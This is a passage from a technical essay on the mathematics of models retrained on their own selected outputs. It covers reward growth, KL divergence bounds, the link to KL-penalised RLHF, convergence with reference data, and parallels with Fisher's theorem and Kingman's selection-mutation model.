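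*Universal statistics of selected values* (2016) gives an example of three populations that start with the same mean and variance in fitness and then diverge. The same happens in the loop. The two-output model has an average e^r of 1.2 and a variance of 0.36, as does a model that produces outputs with e^r = 0.6 and e^r = 1.8 equally often. With unlimited K, both reach an average of 1.5 after one round. After two rounds the averages are 2.0 and 1.68, and in the long run they approach 3 and 1.8. The variance predicts the gain in the next round, but the long-run average depends on the best output the initial model can produce.

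Fisher's theorem is controversial because mean fitness does not always rise. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* splits the change in mean fitness into two parts. One comes from changes in how common each type is and always equals the variance in fitness. The other comes from changes in the fitness of each type and can cancel the first. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) describes populations that move in a cycle as their mean fitness rises and falls. Grafen (2020) points out in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection* that Fisher placed the theorem in a larger model, with a term for a deteriorating environment.

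The lemma for the pure loop avoids this problem because it tracks e^r, which stays fixed. With finite K, an output's selection weight changes with the mix of its rivals, but the threshold argument still holds because it depends only on the ranking of the outputs, which never changes. The argument would fail for a chooser who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, but the theory excludes such preferences because no single reward can describe them.

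### Reference data and the weaker guarantee

In the mixed loop, every round also brings back outputs that nobody has selected. Suppose the loop starts from the reference distribution, so that p_0 = p_ref. Let D_t be the amount by which the average of e^r after t rounds exceeds its starting value, and let G_t be the gain from choice alone in the next round. Mixing then gives

D_{t+1} = s (D_t + G_t)

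Selection adds G_t to the lead, and mixing in the reference data then removes a fraction 1 − s of the total. If the lead is already large, this can remove more than selection added, so average reward can fall. In the two-output example with K = 2, s = 1/2 and reference data that contain 10% good outputs, a model's share of good outputs can fall from 50% to 36% in the first round. The results on average reward in the mixed loop exclude this case by assuming that p_0 = p_ref.

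Even then, they compare the model with its starting point, not with the previous round. Lemma 2.2 guarantees a gain of at least B = ((K − 1)/K) Var_{p_0}(e^r)/e^(r*) in the first round of the pure loop. In the example, B is 0.06.

- Theorem 2.3 of Ferbach and colleagues guarantees a lead of at least s(1 − s)²B in every round from the first onwards, whatever the synthetic share s. In their notation the factor is λ/(1 + λ)³.
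- Their Lemma A.5 guarantees a lead of at least s(1 − s)B in the long run.
- Lemma 4.8 of Zhao and colleagues requires s to be below 1/K. It guarantees a lead of at least s^t Cov_{p_0}(e^r, H) after t rounds, which shrinks towards zero, and shows separately that the lead approaches a positive limit. It gives no figure for that limit.

The factor in Theorem 2.3 is largest at λ = 1/2, where chosen outputs make up a third of the training data. This mix is not necessarily the best for raising reward, because the peak comes from how the proof estimates the variance of the current model. Since a fraction 1 − s of that model consists of reference data, Ferbach and colleagues estimate its variance as at least (1 − s)² times the initial variance. This lower bound becomes very small as s approaches 1, even though the true variance may not.

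For unlimited K, Zhao and colleagues use a better estimate in their Lemma 4.17. The variance of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the variances of its parts, so a single factor of 1 − s is enough. The same estimate strengthens Theorem 2.3 for any K. In the first round the lead is sG_0, which is at least sB. If the lead is at least sB in one round, it is at least s(sB + (1 − s)B) = sB in the next. The lead is therefore at least sB in every round, and this guarantee grows with s up to the pure loop.

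The table compares the guarantees with the true long-run lead in the two-output example with K = 2.

| Synthetic share s | λ | Theorem 2.3 | Lemma A.5 | Improved bound sB | True long-run lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.0089 | 0.0133 | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0150 | 0.030 | 0.142 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 0.0028 | 0.0113 | 0.045 | 0.748 |
| 9/10 | 9 | 0.0005 | 0.0054 | 0.054 | 1.411 |

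The true lead rises steadily with the synthetic share, while the guarantee in Theorem 2.3 falls from the first row to the last. All the guarantees are far too low when most of the data are chosen outputs, because they include only the variance from the reference data.

In a mixed loop that starts from its reference distribution, the average of e^r rises every round in some cases, such as when there are only two reward levels. The more often the model produces higher-reward outputs, the more often the chooser picks them, so each increase leads to another.

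The average also rises in every round with unlimited K. Let a_t be the average of e^r after t rounds, and let f be the ratio p_t/p_0. Zhao and colleagues write one round as a linear operation on f,

L[f](x) = (1 − s) E_{p_0}[f e^r] + s f(x) e^r(x)

followed by division by a_t. Starting from f = 1 and applying L repeatedly shows that the product M_t = a_0 a_1 … a_t equals E_{p_0}[e^r L^t[1]]. The operation L is symmetric and positive for the inner product E_{p_0}[e^r f g], so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives M_t² ≤ M_{t−1} M_{t+1}. Dividing both sides by M_{t−1} M_t yields a_t ≤ a_{t+1} for every round after the first, and the first round is covered by Lemma 2.2.

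Neither argument works for finite K with three or more reward levels, because a better set of outputs can then lead to a worse pick on average. When the chooser picks from a pair with weights 1 and 10, the average weight of its pick is 9.18. If an output with weight 2 replaces the weaker one, the average drops to 8.67, because the chooser picks the weaker output more often than before. This example leaves open whether the average can fall from one round to the next in a loop that starts from its reference distribution.

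Ferbach and colleagues also ran the mixed loop on CIFAR-10 with λ = 1/2. The average reward rose and then levelled off, which they say Theorem 2.3 predicts. But the theorem is equally compatible with a reward that rises and then falls most of the way back.

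## How far the model moves when it trains only on its own chosen outputs

As average reward rises, the model moves away from the initial model. Developers usually want to limit this divergence, D_KL(p_t || p_0). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small value implies that the model keeps most of its original abilities.

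Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this link. They trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use and measured how far its scores fell on unrelated benchmarks. A quadratic function of the divergence between the initial and trained models on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in that drop, and for 96% in a smaller experiment with handwritten digits. However, their formula uses the opposite direction of the KL divergence, D_KL(p_0 || p_t), which behaves very differently in the pure loop.

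### A ceiling that rises every round

Every selection weight is below K, so t rounds of the pure loop multiply any output's probability by less than K^t. The divergence from the initial model is the average of log(p_t/p_0) over the outputs of p_t, which gives

D_KL(p_t || p_0) < t log K

With K = 4, each round adds at most 1.39 nats to this bound, which reaches 13.9 nats after ten rounds. The bound holds whatever the rewards are.

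The divergence also never falls from one round to the next. Splitting off the last round gives

D_KL(p_{t+1} || p_0) = E_{p_{t+1}}[log(p_t/p_0)] + D_KL(p_{t+1} || p_t)

The ratio p_t/p_0 is the product of the selection weights from all rounds so far, so it increases with the reward. By the threshold argument, a round of selection cannot lower the average of any increasing function of the reward, so the first term on the right is at least D_KL(p_t || p_0). The second term is never negative.

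### A ceiling for all rounds

A second ceiling holds for any number of rounds if the top reward level has positive initial probability m. By the growth argument of Zhao and colleagues, no output's probability can then grow by a factor of more than 1/m. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

D_KL(p_t || p_0) ≤ log(1/m)

The divergence approaches this ceiling. Let M be the probability of the top level after t rounds. Sorting outputs into just two groups, top-level and other, discards information and therefore cannot increase the KL divergence:

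D_KL(p_t || p_0) ≥ M log(M/m) + (1 − M) log((1 − M)/(1 − m))

Since M approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches log(1/m). The divergence lies between this expression and the ceiling, so it has the same limit.

In the two-output example, the good output has e^r = 3 and initial probability 0.1, so the limit is log 10, or about 2.30 nats. The table compares the divergence with the first ceiling.

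| Round | Good outputs, K = 2 | Divergence, K = 2 | Ceiling t log 2 | Good outputs, unlimited K | Divergence, unlimited K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.207 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.500 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.14 | 2.08 | 0.750 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.511 | 0.54 | 3.47 | 0.964 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 0.951 | 2.00 | 6.93 | above 0.999 | 2.30 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 2.30 | 13.86 | above 0.999 | 2.30 |

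The first ceiling is below log 10 for three rounds, but even then it is far above the true divergence. K and the size of the rewards affect how quickly the model reaches the final value, but not the value itself.

If the best output is very rare, the second ceiling is too high to be much use. For a one-in-a-billion output, it is 20.7 nats. Suppose the best answer to a prompt is a single text of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the initial model gives each token a probability of 1/2. Then m is 2^−200 and the second ceiling is 139 nats. With K = 4, the first ceiling reaches that level after 100 rounds.

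Any model that produces only top-level outputs must move at least this far. If q is such a model and p_* is the initial model restricted to the top level, then

D_KL(q || p_0) = log(1/m) + D_KL(q || p_*)

The smallest possible value is log(1/m), and only p_* attains it. The pure loop therefore converges to the model closest to the initial one among those with the highest possible reward. Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar tendency in reinforcement learning, where the model also trains on its own samples. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training on outside answers, which can produce an equally accurate model much further from the initial one. In the digit experiment, supervised training on the closest fully correct set of labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

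The opposite divergence, D_KL(p_0 || p_t), has no such upper bound, because it grows as the initial model's lower-reward outputs become rarer. In the two-output example with unlimited K, it reaches 7.6 nats after ten rounds and then grows by about 0.99 nats per round. If forgetting in the loop tracks this divergence, the direction Shenfeld and colleagues measured, then forgetting could continue long after D_KL(p_t || p_0) has levelled off.

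### The number of rounds as a penalty weight

With unlimited K, each round is an exponential tilt, and t of them give

p_t(x) = p_0(x) e^(t r(x)) / Z_t, where Z_t = E_{p_0}[e^(t r)]

This formula is also the solution to the optimisation problem in RLHF, which is to find the model q that maximises

E_q[r] − w D_KL(q || p_0)

The penalty weight w, which most papers call β, sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence from the initial model. With w = 0.5, an extra nat of divergence is worthwhile only if it raises average reward by at least half a unit. The penalty is meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model or losing what it learned earlier.

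Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of the loop give the optimum for w = 1/t. To derive this, take the logarithm of the formula for p_t, which gives log(p_t/p_0) = t r − log Z_t. For any model q it follows that

D_KL(q || p_t) = D_KL(q || p_0) − t E_q[r] + log Z_t

Dividing by t and rearranging gives

E_q[r] − (1/t) D_KL(q || p_0) = (1/t) log Z_t − (1/t) D_KL(q || p_t)

The left-hand side is the RLHF objective with weight 1/t. On the right, only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p_t and negative otherwise. The model after t rounds is therefore the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026) proves the general result this way in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. The only condition on the reward is that Z_t be finite, which is true whenever the reward has an upper limit.

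After two rounds, the model in the example produces good outputs half the time. With w = 1/2, the objective is 0.294 when 50% of outputs are good and 0.284 when 40% or 60% are, so the maximum is where the formula predicts.

More rounds correspond to a weaker penalty, with a weight of 1 after one round, 1/2 after two and 1/10 after ten. The loop has no explicit penalty, but stopping it early has the same effect as imposing one. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the number of rounds.

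The single-round penalty, by contrast, has weight 1 and applies to the distance from the current model. It limits each step but not the total distance, because its reference point moves with the model. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes the same effect in DiffusionNFT, a training method for image generators. With a fixed reference model, DiffusionNFT has the same optimum as KL-penalised reinforcement learning, but repeatedly updating the reference can make the exponential tilts accumulate.

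The tilted model also has the smallest divergence of all models with the same average reward. If another model matched its reward with less divergence, that model would score higher on the objective, but the tilted model already has the highest possible score. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) uses this property to justify tilting.

The equivalence is approximate for finite K. In the earlier model, the three outputs have e^r values of 1, 2 and 4 and initial probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. An exponential tilt would multiply the odds of the second output against the first, and of the third against the second, by the same factor, but one round with K = 2 multiplies them by 1.35 and 1.21 respectively.

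In this example, the divergence after one round is about 1% larger than that of the tilted model with the same average reward, and after eight rounds it is about 2% larger. Those eight rounds move the model about as far as three rounds with unlimited K, so the number of rounds gives the penalty weight directly only when K is very large.

### The same path as policy mirror descent

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same path using a method that uses the rewards explicitly. A language model generates answers, and an automatic checker scores them. The model then trains on all the answers, each weighted in proportion to e^(r/w). In the refreshed version, the newly trained model generates the answers for the next round.

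Shu and colleagues show that exact refreshed training is a form of policy mirror descent, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model that chooses actions. Each step maximises average reward minus a penalty, with weight w, for moving away from the current policy. After t exact rounds, the resulting model maximises average reward minus the same penalty measured from the initial model, with weight w/t. Setting w = 1 gives Ferbach and colleagues' weight of 1/t. In the loop, the chooser's picks determine the weights on the outputs, whereas Shu and colleagues calculate them.

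This version also explains why a new batch can achieve more than further training on the old one. More passes over the old batch cannot add a correct answer that it lacks. Suppose 1% of the initial model's answers are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and w = 1. A batch of 32 answers from the initial model has a 28% chance of containing a correct one. If the model instead generates four batches of eight, with an exact update after each of the first three, the chance that at least one of the 32 answers is correct rises to 90%.

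The second figure depends on the optimistic assumption that early updates raise the share of correct answers even if no correct answer has appeared yet. In practice, an update from eight wrong answers has no correct answer to reinforce. Shu and colleagues account for inexact updates with a separate error term, which lowers the guaranteed probability.

In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters solved 92.0% of a set of school mathematics problems before training. Its best result after training was 95.1% with a fixed batch and 96.4% with refreshed batches. These are single runs, and the two methods had different sampling budgets, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of refreshing.

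### What further reward costs

The formula for p_t also makes sense for values of t between whole rounds, which makes it possible to calculate rates of change. Differentiating log Z_t gives

d(log Z_t)/dt = E_{p_0}[r e^(t r)] / Z_t = E_{p_t}[r]

Differentiating again gives the rate at which average reward rises:

dE_{p_t}[r]/dt = E_{p_t}[r²] − (E_{p_t}[r])² = Var_{p_t}(r)

The divergence is the average of log(p_t/p_0), so it equals t E_{p_t}[r] − log Z_t. By the product rule, its rate of change is

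E_{p_t}[r] + t Var_{p_t}(r) − E_{p_t}[r] = t Var_{p_t}(r)

Shu and colleagues state the first rate. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning control policies, such as those for robots, proves the second for bounded rewards.

Dividing the second rate by the first shows that a small increase in reward adds t nats of divergence per unit of reward. This agrees with the penalty weight, because at the optimum for w = 1/t, reward rises by 1/t units per additional nat. In the two-output example, divergence grows by 1.5 nats per unit of reward gained in the second round and by 4.4 in the fifth.

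The first improvements in reward therefore require little divergence. While the variance stays near its initial value, average reward grows in proportion to t and the divergence in proportion to t². Later, both depend on how quickly the variance falls. The total gain in reward is the area under the curve of Var_{p_t}(r) against t, and the total divergence is the area under t Var_{p_t}(r), so the gain can be finite even if the divergence is infinite.

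### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose the rewards of the initial model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Their density is proportional to e^(−r²/(2σ²)). After t rounds with unlimited K, it is proportional to e^(t r − r²/(2σ²)), and completing the square gives

t r − r²/(2σ²) = −(r − tσ²)²/(2σ²) + t²σ²/2

The first term on the right describes a normal distribution with mean tσ² and the same variance σ² as before. The second does not depend on r, and it equals log Z_t. The divergence is therefore

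D_KL(p_t || p_0) = t × tσ² − t²σ²/2 = t²σ²/2

With σ = 1, ten rounds raise average reward to 10 and the divergence to 50 nats. Under the initial model, the probability of a reward above 10 is about 8 in 10^24. The variance never shrinks, so average reward rises by σ² every round, without limit. The proof that the variance vanishes assumes that the reward has an upper limit, so it does not apply here.

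A finite K slows this growth. With K = 4, the divergence after ten rounds is below 13.9 nats instead of 50. The divergence is still unbounded as rounds continue, because the probability of exceeding any given reward approaches 1, and outputs above that reward can be arbitrarily rare under the initial model.

Rewards with heavier tails can stop the unlimited-K loop. If the initial density is proportional to e^(−2.5r) for positive r, it becomes proportional to e^(−1.5r) after one round and e^(−0.5r) after two. The average of e^r is then infinite, so the formula for the third round is undefined. With finite K the loop can continue, because the selection weight never exceeds K.

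### What a permanent ceiling requires

An upper limit on the reward does not by itself keep the divergence bounded. The table shows this for unlimited K, and its second row gives an approximate divergence for large t.

| Rewards under the initial model | Mass m of the top level | Limit of average reward | Divergence after t rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, 0 and log 3, the higher with probability 0.1 | 0.1 | log 3 | approaches log 10 |
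| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | about log t − 1, no limit |
| Normal, variance σ² | 0 | none | t²σ²/2, no limit |

With evenly spread rewards, the divergence is 1.3 nats after 10 rounds and 3.6 after 100, and it keeps growing slowly without limit. The variance of the reward after t rounds falls roughly as 1/t², fast enough for the total gain in reward to be finite. But the divergence is the area under the curve of t times the variance, which falls only as 1/t, so that area is infinite.

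For any K ≥ 2, the divergence stays bounded if and only if m is positive. The condition is necessary because, for any reward threshold v below the top, the probability of exceeding v approaches 1. By the two-group inequality, the divergence then eventually exceeds any number below log(1/P_0(r > v)). If m = 0, this logarithm grows without limit as v approaches the top reward, so the divergence has no upper bound.

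Digital outputs always satisfy the condition in principle. There are finitely many images of a given size and finitely many texts up to a given length, so some output has the highest reward and a positive probability. The ceiling can still be very large: if a model gave every possible colour image of 32 by 32 pixels the same probability and only one had the highest reward, it would be about 17,000 nats.

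When a model has finitely many outputs, its divergence from the initial model can grow at first as if it had no ceiling. Suppose the model starts with a million equally likely outputs whose rewards closely follow a normal distribution with σ = 1, with a single best output. The divergence cannot exceed log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. The normal formula gives 4.5 nats after three rounds but 18 after six, which is above the ceiling, so the formula must fail by the sixth round. The reward variance shrinks as the model runs out of better outputs, and the divergence levels off.

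Capping the reward lowers the maximum divergence from the initial model. If every reward more than two standard deviations above the mean counts as exactly two, the top level contains 2.3% of the initial model's outputs and the divergence cannot exceed 3.8 nats. But selection then no longer favors an exceptional output over one that just reaches the cap.

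## How reference data bound the divergence

In the pure loop, the only upper bound on the divergence that holds in every round is log(1/m), which is too large to be useful when the best outputs are very rare. In the mixed loop, every round includes reference data, which can keep the model close to the initial model however rare the best outputs are. Whether they do depends on the synthetic share s, the comparison size K and the spread of the rewards.

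### A ceiling for small synthetic shares

Theorem 2.4 of Ferbach and colleagues covers a mixed loop that starts from its reference distribution, so that p_0 = p_ref. If λ, the amount of chosen data per unit of reference data, is below 1/(K − 1), then in every round

D_KL(p_t || p_0) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

Substituting λ = s/(1 − s) turns the condition into s < 1/K and the ceiling into log((1 − s)/(1 − sK)).

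The proof follows the ratio f_t(x) = p_t(x)/p_ref(x), which measures how much more common an output has become than in the reference data. Dividing the formula for the mixed loop by p_ref(x) gives

f_{t+1}(x) = (1 − s) + s f_t(x) H(x)

Let C = (1 − s)/(1 − sK), which is at least 1. At the start every ratio is 1, so no ratio exceeds C. If no ratio exceeds C in one round, then, because the selection weight H(x) is at most K, the next round satisfies

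f_{t+1}(x) ≤ (1 − s) + sKC = C

By induction, no output ever becomes more than C times as common as it is in the reference data. The divergence is the average of log f_t over the model's outputs, so it cannot exceed log C.

The table shows the limit on the synthetic share for three comparison sizes, and the ceiling in nats for two shares below the limit.

| K | λ must be below | s must be below | Ceiling at half the limit on s | Ceiling at 90% of the limit on s |
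|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.41 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 25% | 0.56 | 2.05 |
| 20 | 1/19 | 5% | 0.67 | 2.26 |

The mixed-loop experiments of Ferbach and colleagues mostly fall outside these limits. Their runs on small artificial datasets used λ = 1, which is too large for any K. Their run on CIFAR-10 photographs used λ = 1/2, which satisfies the condition only for K = 2. In that run they kept one image in 20 each round, which suggests K = 20 and a limit of 5% on the synthetic share, but the share was a third. The ten classes of photograph still stayed about equally common, so the loop can be stable well beyond the theorem's range.

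Even for larger shares, the recursion for f_t limits the divergence after a given number of rounds. With K = 4 and s = 1/2, the largest possible ratio roughly doubles each round, and the divergence after ten rounds is at most 7.3 nats, compared with at most 13.9 nats in the pure loop.

If the reference data are real and the initial model only approximates them, p_0 differs from p_ref. The ceiling then applies to the divergence from the reference data, and only in the long run. If a ratio starts above C, the excess shrinks by a factor of at least sK per round.

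### A second ceiling for any share

In the two-output example with K = 2 and reference data that contain 10% good outputs, the model's share p of good outputs follows

p' = 0.1(1 − s) + s(p + p(1 − p)/2)

For s = 0.4, setting p' = p gives p² + 2p − 0.3 = 0, and the loop settles at p = 0.140. The divergence is then 0.008 nats, far below the theorem's bound of log 3 ≈ 1.10. The theorem does not apply for s = 0.8, but the loop still settles, with p = 0.585 and a divergence of 0.71 nats.

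The divergence stays bounded at s = 0.8 because the top reward level has positive mass m. The ratio f_t starts at 1 for every output. Each round multiplies it by a weight that increases with the reward, then mixes in the same constant for every output. The ratio is therefore always highest at the top reward level, so the growth argument for the pure loop still applies and gives the same bound, log(1/m).

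Mixing also lowers it. Let c be the distribution of the chosen outputs in one round. The same argument shows that c is at most 1/m times p_ref, so its divergence from p_ref is at most log(1/m). KL divergence is convex, which means that the divergence of a blend is at most the weighted average of the divergences of its parts. The reference part contributes zero, so

D_KL(p_t || p_0) ≤ s log(1/m)

The table compares the two ceilings with the long-run divergence in the example, including the case of unlimited K.

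| K | s | Long-run share of good outputs | Divergence | Ceiling from Theorem 2.4 | Ceiling s log(1/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.140 | 0.008 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.585 | 0.71 | none | 1.84 |
| Unlimited | 0.4 | 0.271 | 0.12 | none | 0.92 |
| Unlimited | 0.8 | 0.734 | 1.14 | none | 1.84 |

### When the 1/K limit is exact

If the best outputs are extremely rare, log(1/m) is too large to limit divergence much, and the 1/K limit can become decisive. The clearest case is hard best-of-K with continuous rewards, where no single reward value has positive probability.

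Pick any reward threshold. Let q be the share of reference data above it and u the share of the current model's outputs above it. The chooser picks an output above the threshold unless all K outputs are below it, so the next share is

u' = (1 − s)q + s(1 − (1 − u)^K)

For a very high threshold, q is almost zero, and the long-run share approximately satisfies

u = s(1 − (1 − u)^K)

One solution is u = 0. The right-hand side is close to sKu for small u, and its slope falls as u grows. If sK is at most 1, the right-hand side is below u for every positive u, so zero is the only solution. If sK is above 1, there is also a positive solution, and a loop that starts with even a tiny share of outputs above the threshold moves up to that solution. With K = 2, the positive solution is u = 2 − 1/s, which is 75% for s = 0.8. With K = 4 and s = 0.5, it is about 46%.

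This solution does not depend on the threshold. With K = 2 and s = 0.8, at least 75% of the model's outputs eventually lie in the top thousandth of the reference distribution, and the same is true of the top millionth and every smaller top fraction. Probability concentrates at the very top of the reward range, where the reference data have almost none. More than half of the outputs come from the top millionth after 29 rounds. Their long-run share of at least 75% implies a divergence of at least 9.8 nats, by the two-group inequality used for the pure loop. Higher thresholds raise this minimum without limit, so the divergence has no upper bound.

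When s is below the limit, the proof's bound on the ratio is also exact in this setting. With K = 2 and s = 0.4, the highest-reward outputs become three times as common as in the reference data, which is the value of C. Few outputs have rewards that high, so the divergence is only 0.09 nats, compared with an upper bound of 1.10. At s = 1/2, if a share q of reference outputs is above a reward threshold, the long-run share of the model's outputs above it is √q. The top 1% of reference outputs make up 10% of the model's outputs, and the top 0.01% make up 1%. The divergence is still finite, at 1 − log 2, or 0.31 nats, although the ratio has no upper bound. For any s above 1/2, the divergence grows without limit.

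Luce choice is softer than hard choice but comes arbitrarily close to it when rewards are far apart. With K = 2, s = 0.8 and two outputs whose rewards differ hugely, the better output's share ends near or above 75% however rare it was initially, and the rarer it was, the larger the divergence. So when s is above 1/K, the divergence has no upper bound that depends only on s and K.

A limit on how far apart the rewards are does allow a larger share. Let R again be the largest ratio between the e^r values of two outputs. The selection weight is highest when the best possible output faces K − 1 of the worst, which gives

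H(x) ≤ KR/(K + R − 1)

The induction works with this number in place of K, so the condition on the synthetic share becomes

s < 1/K + 1/R − 1/(KR)

In the two-output example, with R = 3 and K = 2, the limit on the share of chosen data, s, rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the ceiling on the divergence at s = 0.4 falls from 1.10 to 0.41 nats. As K grows without bound, the limit on s approaches 1/R, which is 1/3 here, whereas the limit in the original theorem approaches zero.

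### The opposite divergence

The opposite direction, D_KL(p_ref || p_t), needs no condition on K. Every model after the first round contains a fraction 1 − s of the reference distribution, so p_t(x) is at least (1 − s) p_ref(x) for every output. The ratio p_ref/p_t is therefore at most 1/(1 − s), and

D_KL(p_ref || p_t) ≤ log(1/(1 − s))

This bound holds for any choice rule and any initial model. With s = 0.8 the bound is 1.61 nats, and the divergence in the two-output example with K = 2 settles at 0.52 nats. Even when 75% of the outputs concentrate at the highest reward under hard choice, this divergence stays below 1.61 nats, while the usual divergence grows without limit.

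In the pure loop, by contrast, this divergence grows without limit. If forgetting in the loop tracks this divergence, as it did in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, then reference data limit forgetting at any synthetic share below 1, even when they do not limit the usual divergence.

Wei and colleagues use the lower bound on each output's probability to design reference data. To keep a class of pictures at a share of at least θ of the model's outputs, it is enough for the class to make up θ/(1 − s) of the reference data, where s is the synthetic share. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with s = 0.67, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the outputs. Each of these classes then needs about 24% of the reference data, which leaves 3% for the other six classes combined. After 20 rounds, the four classes each made up between 8.4% and 11.3% of the outputs. When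 all ten classes had equal amounts of reference data and s was 0.5, all four ended below 8%.

### Whether the loop settles

Ferbach and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the divergence. This bound does not imply that the loop converges, because the model could keep changing without exceeding it.

Zhao and colleagues prove convergence for s below 1/K. They measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outputs. If two models are a distance d apart, an output can be drawn from each so that the two match with probability 1 − d. After K such draws, the two sets of outputs are identical with probability at least 1 − Kd, and selection then has the same distribution for both. The distributions of chosen outputs are therefore at most Kd apart. Both models receive the same reference data, which reduces the distance to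 at most sKd, which is less than d when s is below 1/K.

If sK is below 1, each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most sK. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the loop therefore converges at a geometric rate to a single limit, whatever the starting model. The limit depends only on the reference data, the synthetic share and the choice rule. The proof does not require bounded rewards.

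In the two-output example with K = 2 and s = 0.4, the guaranteed factor is 0.8. A model that starts with only good outputs is 0.86 away from the limit. After ten rounds, the theorem guarantees a distance of at most 0.09, while the actual distance is 0.001.

Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop converges when s is 1/K or more. A single limit for every starting model is certainly too much to ask. Suppose the reference data in the two-output example contain no good outputs at all, with K = 2 and s = 0.8. The share of good outputs then follows

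p' = 0.8 p(1.5 − p/2)

The share of good outputs has two fixed points, 0 and 0.5. It stays at 0 if the initial model produces no good outputs, and otherwise converges to 0.5. With larger differences in reward, the limit depends on the initial model in the same way for any s above 1/K, so the condition for a unique limit cannot be relaxed without some assumption about the rewards or the reference data.

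They also ask whether convergence slows from geometric to polynomial at exactly s = 1/K. It does under hard best-of-2. If the reference data lack the good output and s = 1/2, that output's share u becomes u' = u − u²/2 in the next round. After t rounds the share has fallen to roughly 2/t, rather than shrinking by a fixed factor each round.

Hard choice is also simpler to analyze above the limit, because the share of outputs above any reward threshold depends only on its previous value, through the formula for u'. If the reference data contain outputs above the threshold, that formula has exactly one fixed point, and the share converges to it for every s below 1. Under Luce choice with three or more reward levels, the next share also depends on how probability is spread within the groups above and below the threshold, so this argument does not apply.

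In October 2026, Wei and colleagues gave a condition that does not involve K. In their model rewards lie between −1 and 1 before the sharpness factor τ multiplies them, so R = e^(2τ). For fixed user preferences, they prove geometric convergence to a unique limit if

s × 2R(2 + R) < 1

The proof shows that replacing one of the K − 1 rivals changes the selection weight by an amount proportional to 1/K, so replacing all of them has a bounded effect, however many there are.

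The limit on s is very strict. Even with R = 1, where the chooser has no preferences, it is 1/6. With R = 3 it is 1/30, so it improves on the 1/K condition only for K above 30. The paper's derivation supports a constant half as large, which would double the permitted share. In the main experiments τ is 5, and the published condition allows about one chosen picture per billion training examples. The experiments used a synthetic share of 10%, and user preferences also drifted. Two runs with different initial preferences still reached similar, nearly uniform mixes of classes.

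### Unlimited comparisons and Kingman's model

With unlimited K, one can write the limit explicitly. The selection weight is e^r(x)/c, where c is the average of e^r over the model's outputs. A model that no longer changes must satisfy

p(x) = (1 − s) p_ref(x) + s p(x) e^r(x)/c

Solving for p(x) gives the formula that both Zhao and colleagues and Wei and colleagues derive:

p(x) = p_ref(x) × (1 − s)/(1 − s e^r(x)/c)

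The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-output example with s = 0.4, c is 1.54 and the good output becomes 2.7 times as common as in the reference data.

Such a c does not always exist. It must be at least s e^(r*), where r* is the highest reward, because otherwise the formula would give negative probabilities near the top. Write x for e^(r − r*), an output's e^r as a fraction of the maximum, so that x lies between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues prove convergence if

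(1 − s) E_ref[1/(1 − x)] > 1

Here E_ref is the average over the reference data. The condition always holds if the top level has positive mass in the reference data, since the average is then infinite. The result also requires that rewards are bounded below and that each output's probability under the initial model is at most a fixed multiple of its probability in the reference data. Under these assumptions, the ratio p_t(x)/p(x) approaches 1 uniformly over all outputs, which is stronger than convergence in total variation.

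Population geneticists had studied the same recursion decades earlier. In 1978 J. F. C. Kingman proposed a model of a large population in which selection and mutation compete. Dereich and Mörters (2012), in *Emergence of condensation in Kingman's model of selection and mutation*, write it as

p_{n+1}(dx) = (1 − β) x p_n(dx)/w_n + β q(dx)

Here x is fitness on a scale from 0 to 1, w_n is the average fitness in generation n, β is the share of mutants and q is the distribution of mutants' fitness. Setting β = 1 − s, x = e^(r − r*) and q to the distribution of x in the reference data gives exactly the mixed loop with unlimited K. Reference data correspond to mutation because they add outputs that do not depend on the current model. Kingman likewise assumed that a mutant's fitness does not depend on its parent's, since mutation destroys the biochemical "house of cards" that evolution has built.

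Kingman's result covers the case that Zhao and colleagues exclude. If (1 − s) E_ref[1/(1 − x)] is below 1, the formula for the limit accounts for only part of the probability, even with the smallest permitted c. The remainder,

γ = 1 − (1 − s) E_ref[1/(1 − x)]

collects at the maximum, although the reference data give the maximum itself zero probability. Mathematicians call this condensation, and *Kingman's House-of-Cards model* (2019) calls γ the size of the condensate. *Kingman's model with random mutation probabilities* (2020) attributes it to the dominance of selection over mutation. Dereich and Mörters mention a comparison with Bose-Einstein condensation, in which a fraction of the particles in a very cold gas occupy the lowest possible energy state.

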